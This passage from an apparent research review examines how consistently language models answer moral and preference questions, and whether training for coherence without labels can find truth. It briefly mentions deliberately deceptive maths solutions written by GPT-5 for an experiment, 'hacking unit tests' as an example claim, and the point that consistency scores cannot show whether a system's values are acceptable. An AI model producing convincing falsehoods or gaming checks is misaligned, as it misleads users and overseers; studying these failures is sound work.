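If Ben says that only numbers matter, his friends can check this against his verdicts on particular cases. Researchers do much the same with large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, which learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. They ask a model many related questions and calculate a consistency measure, a score for how far its answers agree with one another. They normally ask each question in a new conversation, so the model can't look back at its earlier answers and repeat them.

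The three judgements about killing and saving would make a small test of whether a model's answers about a general principle and a concrete case are consistent. A model that endorses the numbers principle in one conversation and condemns the surgeon in another has contradicted itself, whichever answer is right. The tests below mostly compare answers about different cases, or about one case presented in different ways. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

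### Contradictions between reframed questions

In 2023 Nino Scherrer and colleagues gave 28 language models moral scenarios, some clear-cut and some ambiguous, and measured how consistently each model chose. SaGE, a measure from 2024, scores how much a model's answers vary in meaning when the same moral question is reworded. When tested with it, even the best models of the time gave divergent answers. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) describe this earlier work in *Incoherent by Design?* and ask more narrowly whether a model applies a single ethical approach consistently to a single situation.

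The study used four scenarios. In one, a woman with late-stage dementia wakes every morning asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. The others concern a library budget, a hospital budget and an employee who has broken company rules. Each scenario had three prompts worded in terms of duties (deontology), three in terms of outcomes (utilitarianism) and three in terms of character (virtue ethics). Every prompt ended by asking "Is this morally correct?" Three models each answered all 36 prompts, giving 108 answers.

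Contradictions are hard to spot in answers full of qualifications, so human annotators and AI agents running on Google's Gemini worked together to translate each answer into modal logic, which has symbols for what is necessary, possible, obligatory, permissible or forbidden. For each scenario and ethical approach, the researchers then compared the three answers in pairs. The score is the share of the three pairs that conflict, so it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

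One conflict concerns the library. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, defended spreading money evenly across the branches, and the translation recorded this as an obligation. In another answer, it said that favouring the busiest branches could be justified. If an even spread is obligatory, favouring the busiest branches can't be permissible.

The headline result, a contradiction rate of up to 78%, comes from the dementia scenario with the duty prompts, where seven of nine pairs conflicted. Adding up the published scores for all the scenarios gives a much lower rate of about 18% (19 of 108 pairs). The table shows how many of the 12 pairs conflicted for each model and approach.

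| | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Outcomes | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Character | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Some of these conflicts may come from how the method translates answers. In the library case, the first answer called the even spread "morally justifiable" and "morally correct", which could mean permissible. Two policies can both be permissible, so the contradiction depends on translating those words as "obligatory".

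The dementia scenario has a different problem, because two of its duty prompts are about different acts. One is about whether it is right to lie to the mother, and the other is about whether it is right to tell her the truth, yet Nokhiz and colleagues say that their prompts differ only in phrasing and framing. Llama's answer to one was that the right choice depends on motives and consequences, and its answer to the other was that it depends on weighing honesty against harm and considering the long-term effects. The researchers count this pair as inconsistent because the two conditions do not mean the same thing. But a person could accept both answers without contradiction, and the lie may be justified under either. At least one of the seven conflicts behind the 78% figure is therefore not a contradiction in the ordinary sense.

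The study also tested only three small models, with between 7 and 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), far fewer than the leading commercial systems are thought to have. Each model answered each prompt once, so the results can't separate the effect of reframing a question from the variation that might appear if a model answered the same prompt twice. The researchers acknowledge that they used few scenarios, that their prompts may contain unintended cues and that the translation can lose an answer's hedges.

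### Fitting a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, avoided the problem of translation by allowing only two answers. They described two states of the world and told the model to reply "A" or "B" to show which it would prefer. "Prefer" here means only that the model picks one outcome more often than the other. Their 500 outcomes range from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike. Most of these choices are not judgements of right and wrong, though some have moral content, such as choices between numbers of lives in different countries.

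The researchers presented each pair of outcomes in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent. Schwitzgebel and Cushman counted such order effects against philosophers' verdicts, but pooling averages them out before consistency is measured.

The researchers then looked for a utility function, a set of numbers that ranks all the outcomes. Models do not always give the same answer to the same question, so each outcome *x* gets an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which measures how much its utility fluctuates. The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then

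P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 1, 0 and −0.5, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should prefer the first to the second 84% of the time, the second to the third 69% of the time and the first to the third 93% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models and report two main scores. One is the frequency of cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*; preferences without cycles are called transitive. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but for the largest models the rate was below 1%. The other score is how often the fitted utilities predict the model's choices. This accuracy rose steadily with model scale, and the researchers concluded that coherent value systems emerge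 as models grow.

The researchers also calculated exchange rates between lives in different countries. They fitted a curve to a model's utilities for different numbers of lives in each country, then found how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. When the same model is asked directly, its answer may be that it doesn't value one country's people above another's.

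More capable models also had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models' training data overlap. If so, the models did not arrive at their utilities independently, and their agreement adds little support to what they agree on.

### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

Choices can be free of cycles without reflecting any stable reasons. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, therefore test how a model's choices change when an outcome gradually improves. Someone who prefers a mild recession to some other misfortune should normally still prefer the recession when it becomes milder.

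The researchers started with the outcomes used in *Utility Engineering* and kept those with a feature that could vary in degree. Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 helped to identify the feature and wrote three worse and three better versions of each outcome, producing seven-step ladders with the original in the middle. After people had revised some of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 checked 146 ladders by comparing the steps in pairs, judging whether each step changed only the intended feature, and sorting the seven steps after they had been shuffled. The researchers kept the 100 ladders that passed all three checks.

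Each model then compared every step with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder. It made each comparison 20 times, ten in each order. The win rate is the share of those trials in which the model chose the ladder's outcome. Each pairing of a ladder with an outside statement gives a curve of seven win rates, one per step. With 100 ladders and 30 statements, each model has 3,000 curves.

A curve is strictly monotone, in the sense used here, if the win rate never falls as the outcome improves:

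p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃ ≤ p₄ ≤ p₅ ≤ p₆ ≤ p₇.

The researchers give an example of a curve that passes and one that fails:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Fails | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | **0.48** | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The second curve fails because the fifth step wins slightly less often than the fourth, even though it is better. A model's score is the percentage of its curves that pass. The next table gives the scores of the six models that the researchers tested both with and without reasoning, in which a model works through a question in writing before it answers.

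| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models, and the smallest, Nano, gained the most. With reasoning on, Nano did as well as the full-sized GPT-5.4 and better than either larger model without reasoning. But reasoning lowered the score of GLM-4.5-Hybrid.

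The results do not support the claim that coherence grows with scale. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the larger GPT-5.4 in both modes, and the small Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly more than GPT-5.4 scored with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues caution that developers often train small models to imitate large ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. They suggest that this training may make the small models more coherent.

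The failures do not seem to come from uncertainty about which steps are better. When GPT-5.4 compared two steps of the same ladder directly, it chose the better one at least 99% of the time, with reasoning on or off. Yet with reasoning off, most of its curves against outside statements contained at least one reversal, meaning that it chose a worse step over an outside statement more often than it chose a better step over that statement.

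A flat curve passes because its win rate never falls. Flatness is sometimes reasonable, since even the best version of a minor benefit should lose to saving a child's life. But a model can also get a high score by hardly responding to the improvements. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, and its curves were notably flat on average. With reasoning on, only 58.0% of its curves showed a statistically significant upward trend, so at least 22% passed without one.

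Scores also varied by subject. With reasoning on, the average was 89% for ladders about life and species but 39% for personal freedom and 43% for religion. The researchers suggest that models learn people's disagreements about religion and freedom from their training data. This is plausible, but only four ladders concern life and species, three personal freedom and one religion.

### Does a utility function come cheap?

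Ajayi and colleagues argue that the utility functions in *Utility Engineering* prove less than they seem to. They cite the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs for the claim that one can always fit a utility function to a set of pairwise choices. Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. A utility function can summarise choices among a fixed list of outcomes without capturing any reason for them.
2. An agent with coherent values responds to the reasons for its choices, so those values should also guide its choices when the reasons become stronger or weaker.
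3. A good fit to the fixed list therefore doesn't show that the agent has coherent values.

An extreme example is a program that always chooses whichever description comes first in the alphabet. Its choices contain no cycles, and a utility function predicts them perfectly. But if someone improved an outcome and its new description began with a later letter, the program would choose that outcome less often.

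A defender of Mazeika and colleagues can reply that a good fit isn't automatic, because no single ranking can reproduce a cycle and a model that chose at random would produce many cycles. Fitted utilities also predict choices that researchers left out of the fitting. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats this test on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1, with outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the left-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and subject. The models also passed the checks for transitivity.

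This reply shows that the models' choices are orderly, but the alphabetical program would pass the same tests. The left-out choices concern outcomes that the researchers had already used for the fitting, whereas a ladder introduces new versions of an outcome. Ajayi and colleagues are right that the ladder is a harder test of whether a preference depends on the feature that seems to justify it.

However, the two kinds of test conflict less than their scores suggest. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the fitted utilities predicted 94.3% of choices, while only 74.3% of its curves were monotone, even with reasoning on. But a curve counts as monotone only if it doesn't fall at any of its six steps. If each step independently had a 95% chance of not falling, only about 74% of curves would be monotone.

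A utility function of the kind in *Utility Engineering* doesn't guarantee a monotone curve either. Suppose the outside statement has an average utility of 0 and a variance of 0.5. A fourth step with an average utility of 1 and the same variance would beat the outside statement 84% of the time. A fifth step with an average utility of 1.2 but a variance of 1.5 would beat it only 80% of the time, so the curve would fall even though the fifth step has more utility on average. Differences in variance can't explain every failure, because a step with a higher average utility than the outside statement would still win more than half the time, whatever the variances.

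Ajayi and colleagues also report more lenient scores, in case their test seems too strict. On average, 77.2% of curves had a significant upward trend, and a step's position on the ladder helped to predict choices the researchers had held back. They conclude that the models respond to improvements but do not order them reliably. That is a fair summary of the evidence, but it is a weaker claim than saying the models have no coherent preferences. The researchers also concede that models may be unable to tell some neighbouring steps apart. Their check for unintended changes was lenient. Only nine of the 146 ladders clearly passed, and the researchers kept another 115 whose results were inconclusive.

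### When the form of the answer changes

Many of these tests allow only very short answers, whereas people who ask a chatbot for moral advice usually get several paragraphs. In 2024, Jared Moore and colleagues tested whether models' answers to value-laden questions changed when the questions were paraphrased, translated or made open-ended instead of multiple choice. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025), Nair and Wang compare the values behind a model's short choices with those in its longer arguments.

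For the short answers, the researchers used 1,360 everyday dilemmas from an existing collection. In one, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status. Disclosing it expresses values such as honesty and courage, while keeping it private expresses values such as independence and privacy. The model only picks an action. To work out how much weight it gives each of 301 values, the researchers used an algorithm designed to rate players in team games. They treated each value as a player and each action as a team, so a value's rating rises when the model picks an action that expresses it.

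For the long answers, the model was asked for 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those that appealed to its most preferred values. GPT-4o then identified the values in each argument. A value scores higher the earlier it first appears, on average, in the responses that mention it. The consistency measure is the correlation between the two sets of scores. It would be 1 if they lined up perfectly and close to 0 if they were unrelated.

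The correlations were weak in all five model families, though somewhat stronger in the versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions and suit human preferences. Among the long answers, the values in lists of 10 and 20 arguments resembled each other more than either resembled those in lists of five.

These results show that short choices poorly predict how a model will argue at length, at least among the models studied, which all have fewer than 10 billion parameters. The results are weaker evidence that the models' values conflict, because the order of arguments can reflect writing habits as well as priorities, and GPT-4o may have assigned some values wrongly. Repeated long answers from the same model also differed, which limits how closely they could match its short choices.

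Giving a model the option not to choose can affect its answers as much as giving it more room to respond. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) revisits the finding that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. GPT-4o consistently rated the lives as equal when its answer scale included a neutral option, and a ranking of countries appeared only when that option was missing. Greene's shoppers also showed a pattern in their choices, but it would be odd to say that they valued the identical tights differently. The ranking may still show how GPT-4o would choose if it had to, but it is poor evidence that the model judges some lives to be worth more.

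Asking for numbers exposes further inconsistencies. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models to estimate, for instance, how much a person with certain tastes would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel. No single utility function could reproduce the answers, and the discrepancies were large. These are estimates of somebody else's preferences, not moral judgements, but they suggest that a model whose choices can be ranked neatly may still give inconsistent numbers.

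The task surrounding a question also affects the answer. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities they measured were stable when they translated the questions, rephrased them or added unrelated text. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) put the same kinds of choice into realistic tasks, such as writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video blog script. They tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 50 outcomes. The broad ranking of kinds of outcome persisted, but rankings within each kind changed a good deal. The tasks made far more difference than paraphrasing did.

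More capable models were not necessarily more consistent. In a separate experiment, Trhlik and colleagues asked the models to compare countries on traits such as beauty, culture and democracy. For each trait, they checked whether a model's answers differed significantly between each pair of tasks. Sonnet 4.6's answers differed significantly in 33 of 60 comparisons, the most of any model, compared with 15 for the small Llama-3.1-8B.

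Exchange rates between outcomes, such as lives in different regions, changed by a median factor of 2.47 between answers to a bare question and answers given as part of another task. For example, if a model treated ten lives in one region as equal to one in another when answering the bare question, a change of that size would turn the ten into about four or about 25.

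## Training AI systems on consistency without answer labels

Researchers have also used consistency to choose a model's answers, not just to grade them. Developers normally teach a model a task using examples with correct answers, called labels. Some experiments leave out the labels and select answers by how well they fit together. These experiments come closest to testing coherence without anchors, because nobody tells the system which answers to trust at the start. Most use questions about arithmetic, facts or film reviews, so the researchers can check the results against the correct answers afterwards.

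### A search for truth inside the model

A model trained to imitate people's writing may repeat their misconceptions, and one trained to get high ratings from people may make errors that the raters miss. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) therefore examined a model's activations rather than its answers. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text.

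Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two opposite texts. "Are cats mammals?" becomes one text that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No". The researchers first remove the average difference between the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts, which mostly reflects the final word. They then train a probe, a simple formula that converts the activations for a text into a number between 0 and 1. They read this number as the probability that the text is true. The probe learns by minimising a loss, or penalty, averaged over all the questions:

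loss = [p(Yes) − (1 − p(No))]² + [min(p(Yes), p(No))]².

The first part requires consistency, meaning that the probabilities of a statement and its opposite should add up to 1. But a probe that always gave 0.5 would satisfy it. The second part penalises such a probe, because it is zero only when one of the two probabilities is zero.

If the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and swapping the two numbers leaves it unchanged. The loss therefore helps to sort texts into two opposed groups but doesn't determine which group is the true one. Burns and colleagues compared both readings with the correct answers and reported the better score. They also describe a way to identify the true group without the answers, in principle. If two statements fall into different groups, one of them must be false, so the statement that joins them with "and" is false too. The group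 containing the joint statement is then the false one.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for probes trained on correct answers. Putting a series of absurd answers before each question lowered the accuracy of one model's direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed about the same. This suggests that a model's activations can contain information about truth that its answers don't reveal.

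### Other features that satisfy the same loss

The case for contrast-consistent search assumed that few features other than truth would be so consistent. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the loss perfectly. For example, a probe could give "Yes" 1 and "No" 0 if a question mentions a doctor, and do the reverse if it doesn't. The two numbers always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. A second theorem shows that for any probe and any way of sorting the questions, there is a probe with the same loss that sorts them that way.

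This resembles the alternative systems objection to coherentism, but the proofs show only that such probes exist. Training might never find them, and a simple probe might not be able to express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what the method finds in practice. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative fell to 50%, no better than chance, and many of the probes had learned to detect the added word instead. In another test, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion rather than the tone of the review.

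In a third, subtler test, the prompt described Alice as always giving the wrong answer about companies because she dislikes capitalism. The probes differed only in their random starting values. Almost half of them gave wrong answers about companies, as Alice would, but did well on other topics.

Consistency may not have contributed much even where the method succeeded, because a standard statistical technique that ignores consistency and looks only for the direction in which the activations vary most made similar predictions. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes sorting the activations into clusters and adjusting each cluster separately, to reduce the influence of prominent but irrelevant features. But Farquhar and colleagues expect a deeper problem to remain, because representing what different political groups and cultures believe helps a model predict text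 from the internet, and these beliefs can be consistent too. The test with "and" would not expose them, because anyone who consistently believes Ben's moral system will also deny that two opposite statements are both true.

### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, asked for more than consistency. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization, starts with a list of claims and a pretrained model, meaning one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training. It looks for the set of "true" and "false" labels with the highest score

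U = α × P − I.

P measures mutual predictability. For each claim, the model is shown all the other claims with their labels and assigns a probability to the claim's own label, which is hidden. P is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. The term I counts contradictions, using simple rules such as "two different answers to the same sum cannot both be true". α sets the balance between P and I.

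In this report's terms, the quantity I measures inconsistency, while P comes close to the mutual support that C. I. Lewis had in mind. Maximizing P alone has a trivial solution, giving every claim the same label. The rules against contradiction are meant to exclude it.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
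3. Hacking unit tests (cheating the automatic checks on a program) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 cannot both be true, and neither can claims 3 and 4. Labelling 1 and 3 as true is just as consistent as labelling 2 and 4 as true, and someone who believed that deceit is harmless could predict each of the labels in that solution from the others. Consistency therefore does not help the algorithm choose between honesty and deceit. It favours labelling 2 and 4 as true because the pretrained model, given what it has learned about harmlessness, assigns those labels a higher probability.

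The search for labels runs as follows:

1. Label a few claims at random (eight usually works well).
2. Pick a claim and give it the label that is most probable given the other labels.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try the consistent combinations for that pair and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises U. If it lowers U, keep it only sometimes, and less often as the search goes on.
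5. Return to step 2.

This is much like the formal model of reflective equilibrium by Beisbart and colleagues, except that faithfulness to the starting commitments has no weight. In one test, the researchers made all the starting labels wrong, and accuracy fell only moderately. They then used the finished labels to train the model. The table compares the resulting accuracy with the accuracy from training on outside labels and from contrast-consistent search.

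| Task | Labels from outside | Internal coherence maximization | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | not reported |

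In three of the tasks, the algorithm nearly matched training on correct labels. The third task, about helpful and harmless replies, is the closest to ethics. Each of its training labels came from one person, and the answer counted as correct was the majority view of four people. The result of 68.0% therefore means that the algorithm predicted majority opinion slightly better than training on individual opinions did, which is not evidence that the majority was right.

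Wen and colleagues credit most of the success to mutual predictability. Dropping the rules against contradiction made results only moderately worse on the task about misconceptions, but on the task about harmless replies, the search almost always ended up giving every claim the same label. The rules mainly excluded bad solutions, rather like Sidgwick's test of consistency among apparently self-evident propositions.

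Wen and colleagues designed a task to make internal coherence maximization fail. They imagined a person who loves poems about the sun, and counted a poem as better if it contained the word "sun". They gave the model only pairs of poems and the question of which was better. The algorithm did no better than guessing, because the model's learned concept of a good poem does not favour mentions of the sun. The researchers conclude that the algorithm can bring out only concepts that are already salient in the pretrained model.

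They also used a version of the algorithm to train an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. The algorithm labelled which reply in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. The assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with human labels, with higher scores for chat and safety and lower scores for maths and code. But another Anthropic model did the scoring, so the results depend on how well that model judges safety.

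### Where the correct answers come from

If nobody supplies labels, it is puzzling that accuracy should improve at all. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain it by defining coherence as joint predictability. Take one answer to each question in a set and ask how probable the pretrained model makes the whole collection. For answers a₁ to aₙ, their measure is

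χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + … + log₂ P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

The score is never above zero, and a score closer to zero means a more probable collection. Internal coherence maximization is similar but predicts each answer from all the others, not just the earlier ones. Qiu and colleagues compare this difference to a dispute about whether support in a reflective equilibrium can be mutual without being circular. They regard reflective equilibrium as a description of where coherence optimization might end.

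The most coherent set of answers need not contain the most popular answer to each question. In one example, mayonnaise on both burgers and chips is the most likely combination, even though other sauces are more popular on each food separately.

The same can happen with moral answers. Suppose 60% of writers on the surgeon say that he may not operate, and they divide equally among three explanations: Foot's duties, a ban on using people, and Ross's list of duties. The other 40% say that he may, and defend this with the numbers principle. A model that reflects these proportions has to answer both whether he may operate and which principle applies.

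If the model gives the most likely answer to each question separately, it will forbid the operation (60%) and endorse the numbers principle (40%, against 20% for each rival), which contradict each other. The most coherent pair is Ben's, with a probability of 40% and a score of −1.32. Each of the three pairs that forbid the operation has a probability of 20% and a score of −2.32. Maximising coherence would therefore remove the contradiction by permitting the operation, even though most of the writing opposes it, because the surgeon's defenders agree on a reason while his critics are split among three principles. The formula contains no rule of logic, so if enough authors had both forbidden the operation and endorsed the numbers principle, that contradictory pair would have scored highest.

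Qiu and colleagues prove two results that connect coherence with accuracy. The first assumes that we have correct labels for N of the questions, chosen at random. A collection's accuracy on all the questions then differs from its accuracy on the labelled ones by at most

√[ (−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N ],

where δ is the chance that this limit fails. With 1,000 labels and a δ of 1%, the limit is about 32 percentage points for a score of −100 and 16 for a score of −20. Coherence therefore makes performance on the labelled questions a better guide to performance on the rest. With no labels, the formula gives no limit at all.

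The second result, their main theorem, guarantees a minimum accuracy for someone who balances accuracy on the labelled questions against coherence. This minimum is highest when the model that measures coherence is as close as possible to the source of the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues think a pretrained model is usually the closest available, because it has learned from so much text. They warn that the theorem is about worst cases and does not show that coherence beats other methods in practice. They offer only a conjecture, with an informal argument, to explain why maximising coherence with no separate labels can work.

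Their answer to the puzzle is that "the supervised signal is already embedded in the pretrained prior". The prior is the model whose probabilities define coherence. The true answer need not be the most probable one for every question, but the true answers as a whole must be more coherent than the model's average set of answers, or the process may settle on a coherent falsehood. Qiu and colleagues say that coherence amplifies a tendency towards truth "rather than creating it from scratch". Weak foundationalists say the same about agreement among beliefs, and it also holds in the witness model when reports are conditionally independent.

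Their experiments suggest that coherence can be a sign of truth, at least in mathematics. GPT-5 wrote both honest solutions and deliberately wrong but convincing ones for groups of about five related problems. A very small model gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it processed solutions one at a time, but the honest solutions gained more probability from being processed together. This gain is the logarithm of Shogenji's measure of coherence. Qiu and colleagues infer that being plausible across many related contexts is equivalent to being truthful. This inference is too strong because, although a mathematical error usually conflicts with many other results, Ben's verdict on the surgeon need not conflict with anything else he accepts.

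Too much coherence can also make answers worse. When the researchers had a small model repeatedly revise its answers to 100 maths problems based on its other answers, some early runs settled on answers that were coherent but inaccurate. They reduced the problem by drawing about half of the new answers from the original model without giving it the revised answers. With this change, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds, though it had been higher partway through.

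In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 scientific and four emotional questions over 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones without becoming better explanations. The model eventually described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues chose this set-up because it showed the effect most clearly.

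### Harder tests

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues argue that earlier tests of methods that work without answer labels were often too easy, because truth was the most prominent feature of the material, true and false examples were equally common, and every question had a clear answer. They built new tests that lacked these advantages, and no method they tried performed reliably on any of them. The methods included contrast-consistent search and a substitute for internal coherence maximization that needs less compute. In the substitute, a model repeatedly labels examples, using its own earlier labels as a guide.

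One test used public statements that varied independently in factual accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt was about accuracy, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning. Unlike the character Alice, who was an artificial distraction, political leaning is common in real moral and political writing.

Another test mixed solutions to maths problems with political claims about what ought to be done, some typical of liberals and others of conservatives. Canavan and colleagues wanted high scores for correct solutions, low scores for incorrect ones and intermediate scores for the political claims, but the methods were often overconfident about those claims. Adding training on easy, labelled questions only partly helped.

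Intermediate scores are a sensible target if the political claims have no correct answer or the model cannot determine it. A moral realist may think that some of the claims are plainly true and deserve a high score. But even a realist should not trust confident scores when the same methods do not separate accuracy from political leaning.

### Moral questions

None of these experiments tests whether training for coherence improves answers to a set of ethical questions, and no known published trial does. The experiments with comparisons of harmless replies and with political claims come closest.

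The theory suggests that maximising coherence should help when the pretrained model is close to the source of correct answers. This is plausible for arithmetic, because people can check sums and much of what they write about them is right. For ethics, the model's probabilities come from human moral writing, so a realist who relies on them has to assume that this writing tends towards moral truth. Street's evolutionary argument challenges that assumption. Brandt's objection also applies, since the model may assign a judgement high probability only because many people have confidently repeated it.

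The experiments therefore don't show that coherence can work without anchors. They remove the labels but start with a model that already makes some answers more probable than others. These probabilities play the role that initial credibility plays in weak foundationalism, though whether they should play that role in ethics is a separate question.

Qiu and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that false ideologies usually turn out to be incoherent when new observations arrive. Their example is the moral defence of slavery, which conflicted with the idea of universal human rights. But that idea is a moral judgement, not an observation. A defender of slavery could remove the conflict by denying that everyone has such rights. For a model trained only on the writing of slave owners, this might well be the more coherent solution.

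Coherence could still lead a model to moral conclusions that few people have drawn. If most writers accept a principle but ignore what it implies for some group, making the model's answers consistent might reveal the implication. But these methods would probably miss a moral truth that human writing doesn't reflect at all, as with the preference for poems about the sun. If undiscovered principles underlie the difference between killing and letting die, as McMahan suspects, the methods could find them only to the extent that people's judgements already reflect them.

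A constructivist like Street has less reason to worry about independent moral truth, but she has to ask whose standpoint a pretrained model reflects, since it was trained on the writing of millions of people. As the surgeon's case shows, the most coherent answers may reflect the standpoint of the group that writes most uniformly, not that of the person who needs advice.

Qiu and colleagues suggest measuring coherence with a model already trained to behave safely, so that deceptive answers become improbable. The moral content then comes partly from whoever designed that training. Wen and colleagues likewise propose having people write the principles and having the algorithm label which replies follow them best. They add that people would still have to check whether the model interprets the principles as intended.

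## Can a consistency score validate an AI system's values?

One can often reverse all of an AI system's moral judgements without changing its consistency score, even if the test is well designed. This is an objection to offering the score as evidence that the system has learned acceptable values, as a developer might after making its moral answers consistent.

### Reversing every verdict

Suppose a system classifies six acts as obligatory, forbidden or optional, then classifies them again from a paraphrase of each case. Its agreement score is the share of cases in which its two verdicts match. A second system forbids everything the first requires and requires everything the first forbids, but agrees with it about which acts are optional.

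| Act | Original system (case, paraphrase) | Reversed system (case, paraphrase) | Do the two verdicts match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing a patient for his organs | forbidden, forbidden | obligatory, obligatory | Yes, in both systems |
| Framing an innocent man to stop a riot | forbidden, forbidden | obligatory, obligatory | Yes, in both systems |
| Pulling a drowning child out of a shallow pond | obligatory, obligatory | forbidden, forbidden | Yes, in both systems |
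| Keeping a promise to visit a sick friend | obligatory, obligatory | forbidden, forbidden | Yes, in both systems |
| Giving a kidney to a stranger | optional, optional | optional, optional | Yes, in both systems |
| Turning the trolley towards one person | optional, forbidden | optional, obligatory | No, in either system |

Both systems score five out of six, or 83%. If the original system's only mistake is its second verdict on the trolley, it gets 11 of its 12 verdicts right, while its opposite gets three.

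Reversal never makes two matching verdicts differ or two different verdicts match, so it can't change a score that depends only on matches. Reversing the verdicts on only some of the six acts would also leave the score at 83%. This gives 32 different systems with the same score, rather than 64, because reversing "optional" changes nothing. A system could have decent values about everything except, say, the treatment of prisoners, and its agreement score wouldn't show the exception.

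The same is true of tests for transitive preferences. If a system prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *x* to *z*, its opposite prefers *z* to *y*, *y* to *x* and *z* to *x*, which is also transitive. Reversing a cycle of preferences produces another cycle. A utility function can be fitted to the reversed choices by multiplying every average utility by −1 and leaving the variances unchanged. An outcome that won 84% of its comparisons with another now loses 84% of them, and the fitted utilities predict the choices equally well. A system that preferred an asteroid strike to a fall in global poverty could therefore match the best scores that Mazeika and colleagues reported.

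Logic can sometimes distinguish between two moral systems, but not necessarily in favour of the better one. Suppose a rescuer can reach only one of two drowning children. A system that requires her to save both demands the impossible, while a system that forbids her to save either is consistent.

### Moral judgements built into the tests

The ladder test checks whether a model chooses an outcome more often as the outcome improves, so reversing the model's preferences can change the result. If a model's win rates rise from 0.10 to 0.90 over the seven steps, those of a model with the opposite preferences fall from 0.90 to 0.10, so the first model passes and the second fails. A flat curve passes either way. The test can distinguish the two models only because someone has already decided which end of the ladder is better.

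In the study by Ajayi and colleagues, two AI models did most of the work of ranking the steps on each ladder. Claude Opus 4.6, also one of the models under test, wrote the steps from worst to best. It was told that a rational agent should always prefer a higher step to a lower one. Human reviewers then flagged 35 ladders for revision. GPT-5.5 in effect had a veto, since the researchers dropped the 37 ladders that it did not put in exactly the intended order.

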